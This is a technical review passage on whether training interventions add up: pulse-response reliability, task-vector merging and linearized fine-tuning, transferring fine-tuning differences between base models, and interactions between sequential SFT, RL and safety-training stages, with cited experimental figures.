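A measured response is useful for prediction only if the same pulse at the same checkpoint would give a similar result again. Truong (2026) tested this in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, using a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. The pulse tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and then restored it, so it changed an optimizer setting rather than the training data.

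Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 new training runs and continued each one three times. Each continuation was a twin run, and the three used different batches from one another. The response was the difference between the twins in the logarithm (base 10) of the test loss. Reliability compares two variances:

ρ = σ²_checkpoint / (σ²_checkpoint + σ²_continuation)

The numerator measures how much the response truly differs between checkpoints, and the added term in the denominator measures how much it differs between continuations of the same checkpoint. Truong removed the average differences between training runs and compared checkpoints with roughly similar training losses and total weight sizes. Reliability therefore reflects differences that training loss and total weight size largely don't capture.

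At 500 steps, the variance was 0.1334 between checkpoints and 0.0094 between batches, which gives a reliability of 0.93. The pulse's effect on the test loss typically varied by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between different choices of batches.

Reliability fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000. The differences between checkpoints grew, but the variation between continuations grew much faster. To match the reliability of one continuation at 500 steps, an experimenter would need to average about 13 continuations at 2,000 steps. A single twin run may therefore be enough to measure an immediate response but not a lasting one. The figures come from one small network on one artificial task, and Truong cautions that its training may be unusually orderly.

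*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) provides evidence from whole stages of training. It compares 18 post-training runs, nearly all reinforcement learning, that each started from one of two 1.5-billion-parameter models. For each run, it measures the gain in accuracy on each of a set of competition mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved.

Runs by different groups, with different data and algorithms, tended to improve the same problems. Duan used this agreement to estimate the highest correlation that any prediction could be expected to reach with the average gains, which was 0.89 for one starting model and 0.90 for the other. But the shared pattern made up only 28 and 36 per cent of the variance in a single run's gains, and most of the rest was specific to that run.

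However, the average gains on the same problems had a correlation of only 0.25 between the two starting models. This is consistent with state dependence, but the two models also went through different post-training runs, which could also explain the low correlation. Duan would have had to apply the same training to both models to separate the two causes.

### What static descriptions miss

If a checkpoint has a repeatable response, some measurement of its weights or activations might predict that response without any pulses. Truong computed 15 such descriptors, including how each weight matrix spreads its strength across directions and how closely the gradient lines up with the weights. Truong then removed whatever the training loss, test loss and overall weight size could predict.

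Within a training run, the difference between a checkpoint's descriptors and the run's average helped to predict how its response would differ from the average response. The correlation was between 0.33 and 0.46 on runs left out of the fitting.

Truong then used the descriptors to find, for each checkpoint, a partner from a different run that would respond in the same way. Adding the descriptors to the three familiar measurements reduced the average difference in response between partners by 16.1 per cent. But that improvement could have come from fitting more measurements, so Truong reassigned the remaining information in the descriptors to the wrong runs and repeated the analysis 100 times. The median improvement was still 12.9 per cent, and 30 per cent of the repetitions did at least as well as the real descriptors.

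A descriptor can work within runs but fail between them. Suppose that in one run a descriptor takes the values 1, 2 and 3 at checkpoints whose responses are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In another run, the same responses go with the values 3, 4 and 5. The descriptor predicts differences within each run perfectly, but matching checkpoints across the runs by their shared value of 3 would pair a response of 0.3 with one of 0.1.

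Truong's result rules out a strong relationship of the kind tested, but not a weak or more complicated one. When Truong added an artificial signal to the descriptors, the test detected it reliably only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal already there.

Duan also found static measurements to be of limited use. These included how often the starting model solved a problem, how probable it considered a correct solution, and how often a larger model solved the problem. The best measurement or combination explained 30 per cent of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 24 per cent for the other. For final accuracy, the figures were 54 and 58 per cent, because final accuracy partly reflects what the model could already do. A method that predicts final accuracy well may therefore be much worse at predicting the gains from training.

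The measured gains from one existing run predicted the gains of a new run from the same starting model better than the best signal from the starting model did. The correlation averaged 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for that signal. This method needs no theory of why some problems improve, but it does require a completed, similar training run from the same checkpoint.

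## Adding the weight changes of separately fine-tuned models

A developer who wants one model with two skills doesn't have to train it on one task after the other. Another option is to fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on task A and one on task B, subtract the base weights from each, and add both differences to the base:

θ_merged = θ_0 + α(τ_A + τ_B)

Here τ_A and τ_B are the task vectors and α scales them. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this method, known as *task arithmetic*, in 2023. They found that adding task vectors could improve a model on several tasks at once, and that subtracting one could make the model lose a skill.

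When two models are fine-tuned separately, neither run starts from a model that the other has changed, so order can't matter as it can in sequential training. The two fixed weight changes are added exactly, but their combined effect on behaviour may still differ from the sum of their separate effects, and only an interaction between the changes can cause that difference.

### Sums at full strength

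In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, separately on eight image classification tasks. The eight models averaged 92.8 per cent accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 48.4 per cent for the base model. Adding all eight task vectors at full strength (α = 1) produced a model that averaged 32.0 per cent, worse than the base. With the α that performed best on validation data, the merged model averaged 73.5 per cent.

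This agrees with Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's activation test, in which pairs of updates added well when scaled to 0.3 of a task vector but often not at full size. Eight vectors also form 28 pairs that can interact. Reducing α to a quarter cuts each vector's own effect to about a quarter but cuts a pairwise interaction to about a sixteenth.

A poor result can also arise without interactions, if each vector harms the other tasks by itself and the harms add up. Suppose a model is tested on one question from each task. The table shows how far the right answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong answer, so a positive number means the model answers correctly.

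| Margin | Base | Effect of τ_A | Effect of τ_B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question from task A | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Question from task B | −1 | −2.5 | +3 | −0.5 |

The merged model gets the question from task B wrong even though all the effects add exactly. A developer could have predicted this failure by measuring the effect of each vector on both questions. Good accuracy after merging therefore requires more than additivity, since each vector must also have little effect on the other tasks.

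### Linearized fine-tuning

One way to make the outputs add exactly is to replace the network f with its first-order approximation around the base weights and train that instead:

f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

The gradient stays fixed at its value for the base model, so each output changes in proportion to the weight change, and the effects of two task vectors on the output add up however much each vector is scaled. This holds for raw outputs such as logits, but not for accuracy or probability.

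It also holds only for adding finished task vectors. If a developer trains a linearized model on A and then on B, the two stages can still interact. The outputs are linear in the weights but the loss is curved, so training on A changes the errors used to calculate B's gradients.

Training f_lin by gradient descent on a squared error is a form of regression with the neural tangent kernel k (the overlap between the gradients of two inputs), which here stays fixed. After training on the examples x_1 to x_n, the output on any input x has changed by

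Σ_i β_i k(x_i, x)

where the coefficients β_i depend on the training data. Fine-tuning on task A leaves an input from task B unchanged only if all these kernel values are zero or their contributions cancel. Nothing about linearity makes that happen.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) define the condition needed for the effects of task vectors to add, which they call *weight disentanglement*. Each task vector must change the outputs only on its own task's inputs, whatever other vectors the developer adds. A disentangled model need not be linear. For example, the effects of changing x and y add in x² + y², but neither effect is proportional to the size of the change.

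Linearity alone is not enough for task vectors to combine well. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied linearized fine-tuning to a randomly initialized network, which averaged 27.8 per cent on single tasks. Adding all eight task vectors gave 3.8 per cent, no better than the untrained network's 5.3 per cent. Since the outputs of a linearized model add exactly, each vector must have changed the outputs on the other tasks and lowered accuracy there. When the same procedure was applied to pretrained CLIP, the summed vectors scored 76.5 per cent, so the separation between tasks seems to develop during pretraining.

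Even with pretrained weights, some off-task effects remain. In Sommariva and colleagues' tests, the full-strength sum of eight linearized task vectors scored 77.4 per cent, or 88 per cent of what the separate linearized models achieved. Off-task effects account for the whole loss. Tuning α raised the score by only 1.5 points, compared with 41.5 points for ordinary fine-tuning. This is probably because interactions caused much of the damage in the ordinary model, and a smaller α weakens interactions faster than useful effects. In a linearized model, a smaller α weakens useful and harmful effects equally.

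### Why fine-tuning changes other answers

Fine-tuning a model on one task can have unavoidable effects on its behavior elsewhere, even when the weights barely change. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, calls these effects *spillover* and measures them as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on some other set of inputs.

Fine-tuning a linear model on one example can also change its output on an unrelated input. Suppose the model has two weights. Its output on the fine-tuning example has the gradient (1, 0) and must rise by 1, while its output on the unrelated input has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). Gradient descent on the example raises only the first weight, by 1, so the unrelated output rises by 0.6. Moving the weights less would reduce this effect, but the model would no longer fit the example.

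A larger weight change, (1, −0.75), would solve the problem. It also raises the first output by 1, but it changes the other output by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Gradient descent doesn't find this solution because the gradient on the fine-tuning example is zero for the second weight.

For general networks, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

spillover ≥ c (γ‖r‖/σ)²

where c is a constant, r is the initial error on the fine-tuning examples, and σ is the most that their outputs can change per unit of weight movement. The number γ is the *tangent-space overlap*. To find it, take every direction that combines the gradients of the fine-tuning examples, calculate the root-mean-square change that a unit step in that direction would cause on the other inputs, and keep the smallest value. In the two-weight example γ is 0.6, and the spillover is 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

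Because γ is a minimum, the bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Adding a single example whose gradient doesn't affect the other inputs makes γ zero, so the bound guarantees nothing, even if the first example still causes spillover. The proof also assumes a squared-error loss and training that stays close to the base weights. When Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on linear and simple nonlinear models, spillover followed the overlap between gradients, and the distance between inputs did not predict it.

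Spillover is compatible with additivity because it is part of each update's separate effect. In a linearized model, the spillovers of several task vectors add like any other effect on the outputs. Because of spillover, a developer who wants to predict a merged model's behaviour on some observable has to measure the effect of every vector on it, even those from seemingly unrelated tasks.

### How linear ordinary fine-tuning is

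If a network stayed close to its linearization during ordinary fine-tuning, the effects of task vectors on its outputs would be nearly additive without any special training. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this for CLIP by applying ordinary task vectors to the linearized network. Accuracy with all eight task vectors added together fell from 71.4 to 57.1 per cent, and single-task accuracy also dropped, so the ordinary vectors had relied on the network's nonlinear response.

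Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2025), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, asked whether a developer could keep fine-tuning in the linear range by adding a penalty to the loss, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖², which pulls the weights back toward the base. For gradient descent on a squared error, they prove that after training time t the weights have moved at most

C(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

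where C depends on the initial error and on how sharply the outputs respond to the weights. Without the penalty, this limit grows in proportion to t. With the penalty, it never exceeds C/λ. Their bound on the difference in outputs between the fine-tuned and linearized models is weaker, because it keeps growing with training time even when the penalty is strong.

The main experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. The tasks were CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable) and SST-2 (film reviews). The table shows how far the weights moved, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models, and the accuracy.

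| Penalty λ | CoLA: distance | Output gap | Accuracy | SST-2: distance | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a moderate penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy. But the improvement in linearity is small. On SST-2, a penalty of 0.1 made the output gap larger, and a penalty of 10 reduced it by only 18 per cent while cutting the movement of the weights more than sevenfold. At that penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, was still 0.43. If that is an average per review, it is about what you would get if one model gave a review a 95 per cent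 chance of being positive and the other gave it 54 per cent. Staying near the base weights therefore didn't make these models nearly linear. The experiment compared each model with its own linearization and didn't add updates from different tasks.

### Training updates so that they add

Sommariva and colleagues tried to get additive effects from an ordinary network by training it to imitate a linearized one, a technique called distillation. For each task, they train two models from the same base weights at the same time. The teacher is linearized and learns the task directly. The student is an ordinary network whose loss has three parts:

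1. The usual loss on the task.
2. The squared difference between the student's and the teacher's activations in the last hidden layer.
3. A penalty on weight changes that would alter the outputs on a broad reference dataset.

Before comparing activations, they scale both models' task vectors by the same random fraction between 0.5 and 1, drawn anew at each step, so the student has to match the linear response at partial as well as full strength. The penalty, which also applies to the teacher, has the form τᵀGτ, where the matrix G approximates how strongly each direction in the weights affects outputs on the reference data. These data are a sample of images from ImageNet-21k or 100,000 texts from the C4 web corpus. In the two-weight example of spillover, such a penalty would favour the longer move that leaves the unrelated output alone.

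The table shows average accuracy after merging, with the best α in brackets. The image tasks use the small CLIP model. In the language tasks, T5-base, an older text model, predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

| Fine-tuning method | 8 image tasks | 14 image tasks | 6 language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 48.4% | 57.8% | 61.7% |
| Ordinary | 32.0% (73.5%) | 15.6% (68.9%) | 42.0% (78.2%) |
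| Linearized | 77.4% (78.9%) | 73.7% (76.7%) | 76.0% (76.4%) |
| Distilled | 88.3% (88.3%) | 85.9% (86.0%) | 82.3% (82.4%) |
| Separate ordinary models | 92.8% | 90.2% | 85.9% |

The distilled vectors work almost as well at full strength as at the best strength, so a developer doesn't need validation data to choose α. They also beat the linearized vectors on every benchmark, partly because the student isn't restricted to the first-order approximation and so can fit each task better than its linearized teacher.

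Sommariva and colleagues removed one component of the method at a time. Distillation contributed most to making the network linear, and the penalty contributed most to confining each vector's effects to its own task. The penalty alone gave merged accuracy closer to the full method's than distillation alone did, so off-task effects seem to limit merged accuracy more than departures from linearity do.

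Results for linearized models support this. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes a similar penalty for linearized fine-tuning, calculated from the other tasks the developer plans to merge. In Sommariva and colleagues' comparison, the penalty raised the full-strength score on the eight image tasks from 77.4 to 86.0 per cent. Changes in a linearized model's outputs add exactly with or without the penalty, so smaller off-task effects must explain the gain.

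Distillation takes about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and uses twice the memory, and it can't repair task vectors that someone else has already trained. The evidence for generative language models is preliminary. Sommariva and colleagues used distillation without the penalty to train one version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for helpfulness and another for verbosity, then merged the two. The trade-off between the two qualities nearly matched that of linearized training when a reward model scored the answers, but was slightly worse in a pairwise preference test.

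### Moving a fine-tuning difference to a newer base model

A weight difference computed from one base model can also be added to another. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of base Llama 3.0 8B from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to base Llama 3.1 8B. Developers could use this method to avoid repeating the fine-tuning for each new base model.

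Their scores also allow a four-model test. Update A is whatever changed between the two base models, Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, and update B is the fixed weight difference. The interaction is the effect of adding that difference to Llama 3.1 minus the effect of adding it to Llama 3.0.

| Benchmark | Effect on Llama 3.0 | Effect on Llama 3.1 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +25.5 | +23.2 | −2.3 |
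| MATH (competition mathematics) | +11.5 | +10.6 | −0.9 |
| ARC (school science) | +2.7 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +1.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +4.8 |

The effects are very similar, including the small loss on MMLU. But this is an easy case, because the two base models scored within 2 points of each other on every benchmark. Additivity is harder to achieve when the newer model already has the skill that the weight difference would add.

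Lin and colleagues found such a case when they fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Sinhala, which raised its score on a multilingual knowledge test from 23.3 to 29.0 per cent. Llama 3.1 Instruct already scored 33.0 per cent, and adding the Sinhala weight change lowered this to 32.3. The interaction is −6.4 points, with a normalized error of 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for two fully redundant updates. In Turkish, where the newer model had no such advantage, adding the Turkish weight change raised Llama 3.0's score by 12.4 points and Llama 3.1's by 15.5.

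In a more controlled experiment, Lin and colleagues used five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The first three came from general pretraining, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The last two came from the middle and end of a further stage on selected data, including scientific and mathematical text. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems and added the resulting weight difference to each of the other four. The table gives the change in GSM8K score. If a difference had the same effect on every checkpoint, all the values in its row would be equal.

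| Source of the difference | Added to 1 | Added to 2 | Added to 3 | Added to 4 | Added to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | +31.9 | +7.2 | +7.6 | −37.0 | −45.9 |
| Checkpoint 2 | +5.8 | +31.3 | +15.4 | −38.6 | −48.2 |
| Checkpoint 3 | +1.1 | +5.6 | +36.0 | +4.1 | +4.8 |
| Checkpoint 4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.8 | +11.2 | +11.6 |
| Checkpoint 5 | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.4 | +8.4 | +10.0 |

The effects of the weight changes transfer almost unchanged between checkpoints 4 and 5, but mostly shrink or reverse between other checkpoints. The weight change from checkpoint 1 raised that checkpoint's score by 31.9 points but lowered checkpoint 5's by 45.9.

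Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between *linearly connected* models, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. They infer this from which transfers succeed. The table fits that explanation, but success could also depend on how far apart the weights are or how much mathematics each checkpoint has already learned.

Further fine-tuning on the same problems removed most of the damage. Checkpoint 5 scored between 17.3 and 77.1 per cent after the four transfers, and between 77.2 and 78.8 per cent in all four cases after more training. A harmful interaction in the weights can therefore be temporary if the developer keeps training the affected skill.

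### Interactions between layers of one update

A single fine-tuning update changes many layers, and those changes can interact. The simplest two-layer network multiplies two weights, a and b. If both start at 1 and an update raises each to 2, changing either weight alone increases the output from 1 to 2, but changing both increases it to 4. Adding the two separate increases would give an output of 3, so the interaction contributes the remaining 1.

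In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) measures this interaction in language models by joining the early layers of the base or fine-tuned model to the late layers of either one, with the boundary at about 60 per cent of the network's depth. At the first position where the two original models predict different next tokens, Zhou subtracts the logit of the base model's token from the logit of the fine-tuned model's token. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a ceiling can't produce the interaction.

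In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, switching to the fine-tuned late layers raised this difference by an average of 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 logits when they came from the fine-tuned model. The interaction, which is the second increase minus the first, averaged 1.68 logits and was positive in all five pairs. In a linearized model it would be zero, because the contributions of all the weights add. Zhou's choice of position probably makes the interaction look larger than it usually is, since it was 56 per cent as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

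Not every fine-tuned model shows the effect. Among seven released models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 logits. On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a model trained for mathematics, raised the difference by 3.43 logits when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. Large changes in the late layers can therefore work almost independently of changes in the early layers.

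To test whether the training task affects the interaction, Zhou fine-tuned pairs of models to give identical answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One model in each pair received the request in ordinary language, and the other had to learn an invented code for each format. Both learned the task almost perfectly. The codes increased the interaction by an average of 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose for all three seeds in each model. In two of the three Llama runs with codes, however, the interaction was still negative, so the late-layer changes worked better after the base model's early layers than after the early layers they were trained with.

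## Whole training stages run one after another

Adding separately trained weight changes avoids the question of order, but developers usually run training stages in sequence, and each stage can take thousands of steps. *Rufus-Air* (2026) is an open recipe with eight stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example responses, using 9 million samples. *Rufus-Air* lists how much each stage changed scores on the benchmarks it was meant to improve. The changes from one stage to the next always sum to the total change, so testing additivity also requires running each stage alone from the base model. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides those runs for a sequence of four stages.

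### Four stages, alone and in sequence

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, then on answering questions with a search engine, then on customer service for an online shop, and then on following precise instructions. The mathematics and instruction stages used only reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates responses and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The search and customer service stages began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the format of tool calls, then continued with RL. Wang and colleagues also ran each stage separately from the base model.

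The table gives five of the eleven scores. AIME is a mathematics competition, Natural Questions tests search, Retail tests customer service, IF-Eval tests instruction following, and MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge.

| Training | AIME | Natural Questions | Retail | IF-Eval | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics only | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 | 79.0 |
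| Search only | 9.79 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 62.4 | 79.2 |
| E-commerce only | 6.25 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 70.1 |
| Instructions only | 0.00 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 80.2 |
| Mathematics, search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
| Mathematics, search, e-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| All four in sequence | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 79.5 |

The first two stages, mathematics and search, already interact. On Natural Questions, mathematics alone adds 8.7 points and search alone adds 36.6, so adding the effects predicts a score of 58.6 after both stages. The actual score is 45.2, which makes the interaction −13.4 points, with a normalized error of 0.30. Adding the two effects on the logit of the average score predicts 64.7, which is further off. On AIME the interaction is −5.8 points. The two stages are fully redundant on MMLU-Redux, where either one alone raises the score from 65 to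 79 and running both also gives 79. The interaction there is −13.9 points, with a normalized error of 0.50.

Additive predictions are much less accurate for the e-commerce stage. As the third stage, it cut AIME from 23.33 to 6.04 and Natural Questions from 45.2 to 14.6. Applied directly to the base model, it lowered AIME by only 0.2 points and raised Natural Questions by 6.0. The additive prediction for Natural Questions after three stages is 64.6, which is 50 points too high. No order-preserving rescaling of the scores could make the effects add, because the stage raises the Natural Questions score of the base model and lowers that of the model that has learned to search.

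A measurement from the base model did not show this harm because the base model solved so few AIME problems that the e-commerce stage had almost nothing to damage. The same problem will arise whenever a developer measures a late stage's effect on a base model that lacks the skills taught by the earlier stages.

Seed noise is unlikely to explain errors of this size. Wang and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs for every score except AIME, and most are below 2 points. But some are 0.0, which suggests that they evaluated one trained model three times rather than training three. If each of the four trained models in the three-stage test varied by 4.4 points between seeds, as in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiment, the prediction error would have a standard deviation of 8.8 points. An error of 50 points would still be far outside that range, but the −13.4 interaction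 between mathematics and search would be less certain.

Stages that use RL have an additional source of interaction. The model trains on its own responses, so the same prompts and rewards produce different training data when the stage starts from a different model.

### Forgetting, recovery and overwriting

After the e-commerce stage, the model scores much as if it had skipped the two earlier stages. Its AIME score is 6.04, compared with 6.25 after e-commerce training alone, and the two versions score within 5 points on eight of the eleven benchmarks. This suggests a simpler prediction than adding effects, which is to use the score from the latest stage run alone. The table compares the average absolute error of the two predictions over all eleven benchmarks.

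| Latest stage | Adding all separate effects | Latest stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| E-commerce | 26.3 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 26.7 | 12.6 |

Predicting the result from the latest stage alone works better each time than adding the effects, although this comes from one sequence in one model, and the rule fits some skills badly. The model's mathematics performance barely fell after the search stage. The model also kept its customer service skill through the instruction stage, with a Retail score of 29.6 compared with 4.6 after instruction training alone. Adding the effects predicts a similar score of 32.3.

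Scores on simple search questions recovered in the last stage, instruction training, even though it contained no search training. Natural Questions rose from 14.6 to 33.5, and the average on two other sets rose from 13.2 to 44.9. Instruction training alone, starting from the base model, raised the average on those two sets to 45.1. On questions that need several searches, it reached 25.3, compared with 25.0 for the full sequence. The last stage could therefore have produced the full sequence's scores on the two simple sets and the questions that need several searches without any help from the search stage. On Natural Questions, however, the full sequence scored 7.1 points higher than instruction training alone, which may reflect something the model had retained.

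On AIME, however, instruction training lowered the base model's score from 6.46 to zero but raised the score of the model already trained on the first three stages by 4.2 points. A complete loss of mathematical ability is hard to reconcile with a 15-point gain on MMLU-Redux, so the instruction-only model may have given its AIME answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

A further experiment shows overwriting more directly. Wang and colleagues ran SFT on successful responses from the four separately trained models, starting once from the base model and once from the model that had completed all four stages.

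| Benchmark | Base, before and after | Four-stage model, before and after | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 6.5 → 20.0 | 10.2 → 22.3 | −1.5 |
| Natural Questions | 13.3 → 48.0 | 33.5 → 48.4 | −19.8 |
| Retail | 3.5 → 10.1 | 29.6 → 22.3 | −13.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.0 → 57.3 | 84.8 → 53.8 | −42.3 |

On every benchmark except Retail, the two runs ended within 4 points of each other, even where they had started almost 40 points apart. A stage that moves any model to about the same score can't have an additive effect, because its effect depends on how far the model starts from that score. The two runs' weight changes had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with about 0.05 for SFT on unrelated tasks. Yet these similar changes raised the IF-Eval score by 11 points in one model and lowered it by 31 in the other.

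SFT changed the weights three to seven times as much as RL did, and Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT is more likely to overwrite existing skills. The model kept its customer service skills through the final RL stage, which fits this conclusion. The drop of only 2.5 points on AIME after the search stage doesn't fit, because that stage also included SFT.

They also compared the weight changes from the RL part of each stage and found them almost perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.004 in absolute value. But perpendicular updates can still interact, as in the earlier example of x + y + xy. The comparison also leaves out the larger weight changes from SFT.

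Wang and colleagues ran the stages in only one order, to imitate a realistic pipeline. Their data therefore measure how the stages interact in that order, but not how changing the order would affect the results.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in both orders

Developers who train models to reason normally run SFT before RL. According to *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), this sequence reportedly works better than either stage alone, but developers disagree about why and how much SFT to use. The DeepSeek-R1 report says some initial SFT is necessary, the Llama 4 report warns that too much can limit later RL, and another group found that RL did better without initial SFT. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says a systematic comparison of the two methods is still missing.

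Running all the stages in sequence can improve a model more than any single stage does, but still by less than the sum of the stages' separate gains, so outperforming each stage alone doesn't settle whether the effects add.

*SRFT* (2025) compared both orders of SFT and RL on reasoning benchmarks. SFT followed by RL gave better results on all of them than RL followed by SFT, so the effects of the two stages must fail to add up in at least one order. When SFT came after RL, the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words, levelled off after about 90 steps. The study interprets this as a loss of plasticity, in which RL left the model less able to learn from later training. If so, the effect of SFT depends on the training that came before it, which would prevent the effects from adding.

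ACLArena gives a clearer example of why the order matters. When Wang and colleagues applied RL to the search task without SFT first, the model produced fewer validly formatted responses and hit the length limit more often. RL can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. A model that rarely makes a valid tool call gets little useful reward, so training it on a few examples of the format first can change what it learns from RL.

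### Safety training followed by other training

A developer may train a model to avoid harmful or biased answers, then release it to users who fine-tune it for something else. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (Ung, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested safety training both before and after capability training on Llama 2 7B. The study paired three capability tasks with three safety tasks and trained for 100 steps on each, with the same number of examples for every task. The capability tasks were ARC and two versions of CommonsenseQA (CQA and CQA2), which all involve answering questions. The safety tasks were ToxiGen (judging whether a statement is toxic), BBQ (answering questions that can expose social bias) and SaFeRDialogues (responding well after someone points out an offensive remark). The table gives average accuracy over three seeds.

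| Pair | Safety score, safety first | Safety score, safety last | Capability score, safety first | Capability score, safety last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, ToxiGen | 84.3 | 90.8 | 75.2 | 77.1 |
| ARC, BBQ | 54.6 | 97.7 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| ARC, SaFeRDialogues | 94.3 | 98.1 | 76.0 | 76.8 |
| CQA, ToxiGen | 87.2 | 90.4 | 72.8 | 70.3 |
| CQA, BBQ | 51.2 | 97.8 | 71.3 | 53.4 |
| CQA, SaFeRDialogues | 96.6 | 96.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
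| CQA2, ToxiGen | 53.1 | 91.0 | 60.6 | 51.8 |
| CQA2, BBQ | 84.5 | 98.2 | 59.4 | 53.7 |
| CQA2, SaFeRDialogues | 93.1 | 98.7 | 60.2 | 62.1 |

In all nine pairs, the safety score was between 0.1 and 47 points higher when safety training came last. Capability scores depended less on the order, though the CQA score fell 18 points when BBQ training followed CQA training. Ung and colleagues suggest that similar question formats may have protected some of the capability tasks.

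These results limit what the interactions can be, even without scores for the base model. Training on BBQ alone gave a BBQ score of 98.0, and training on ARC afterwards lowered it to 54.6. Additivity would hold for that order only if ARC training also lowered the base model's BBQ score by about 43 points. The opposite order, which ended at 97.7, would then have an interaction of about +43. Whatever the base model's scores, the two interactions differ by about 43 points, so at least one must be larger than 21 points, positive or negative. A base model that guessed among BBQ's three possible answers would score about 33 and couldn't lose 43 points, so the interaction is probably strongly negative when BBQ training comes first.

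Ung and colleagues offer an explanation based on curvature. When training on the safety task has reached a minimum of that task's loss, the gradient there is zero. A later weight change Δθ then raises the safety loss by approximately

½ Δθ · H Δθ ≤ ½ρ‖Δθ‖²

where H is the Hessian of the safety loss and ρ is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. Near the minimum, almost any movement makes the safety loss worse. At the base checkpoint the gradient isn't zero, so the same movement could raise or lower the loss. Capability training can therefore be harmless to safety when tested from the base model and harmful after safety training.

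The measured curvature was highest for BBQ and ToxiGen, the two safety tasks where forgetting was greatest. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in average forgetting, but six data points are few, and the tasks also differ in other ways, including format. A higher learning rate in the second stage also increased forgetting, as the formula predicts if the higher rate leads to larger weight changes.

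Average accuracy can hide a larger loss of a safety skill for one group. When a model was trained on ToxiGen and then on CQA2, its accuracy on statements about Muslims fell 10 points more than its average accuracy did. A developer who needs the effects to add up for each group would have to test each group separately.

In a third stage, Ung and colleagues trained again on just 5 per cent of the safety data, about 113 examples. Safety scores returned almost to their original level, and capability fell only slightly.

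### Why a lost skill can return quickly

So little retraining would be unlikely to rebuild a skill from nothing, so fine-tuning may stop a model from using a skill long before it removes the internal features the skill depends on. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand into several interchangeable sequences. They pretrained a 12.6-million-parameter transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half the expansion rules.

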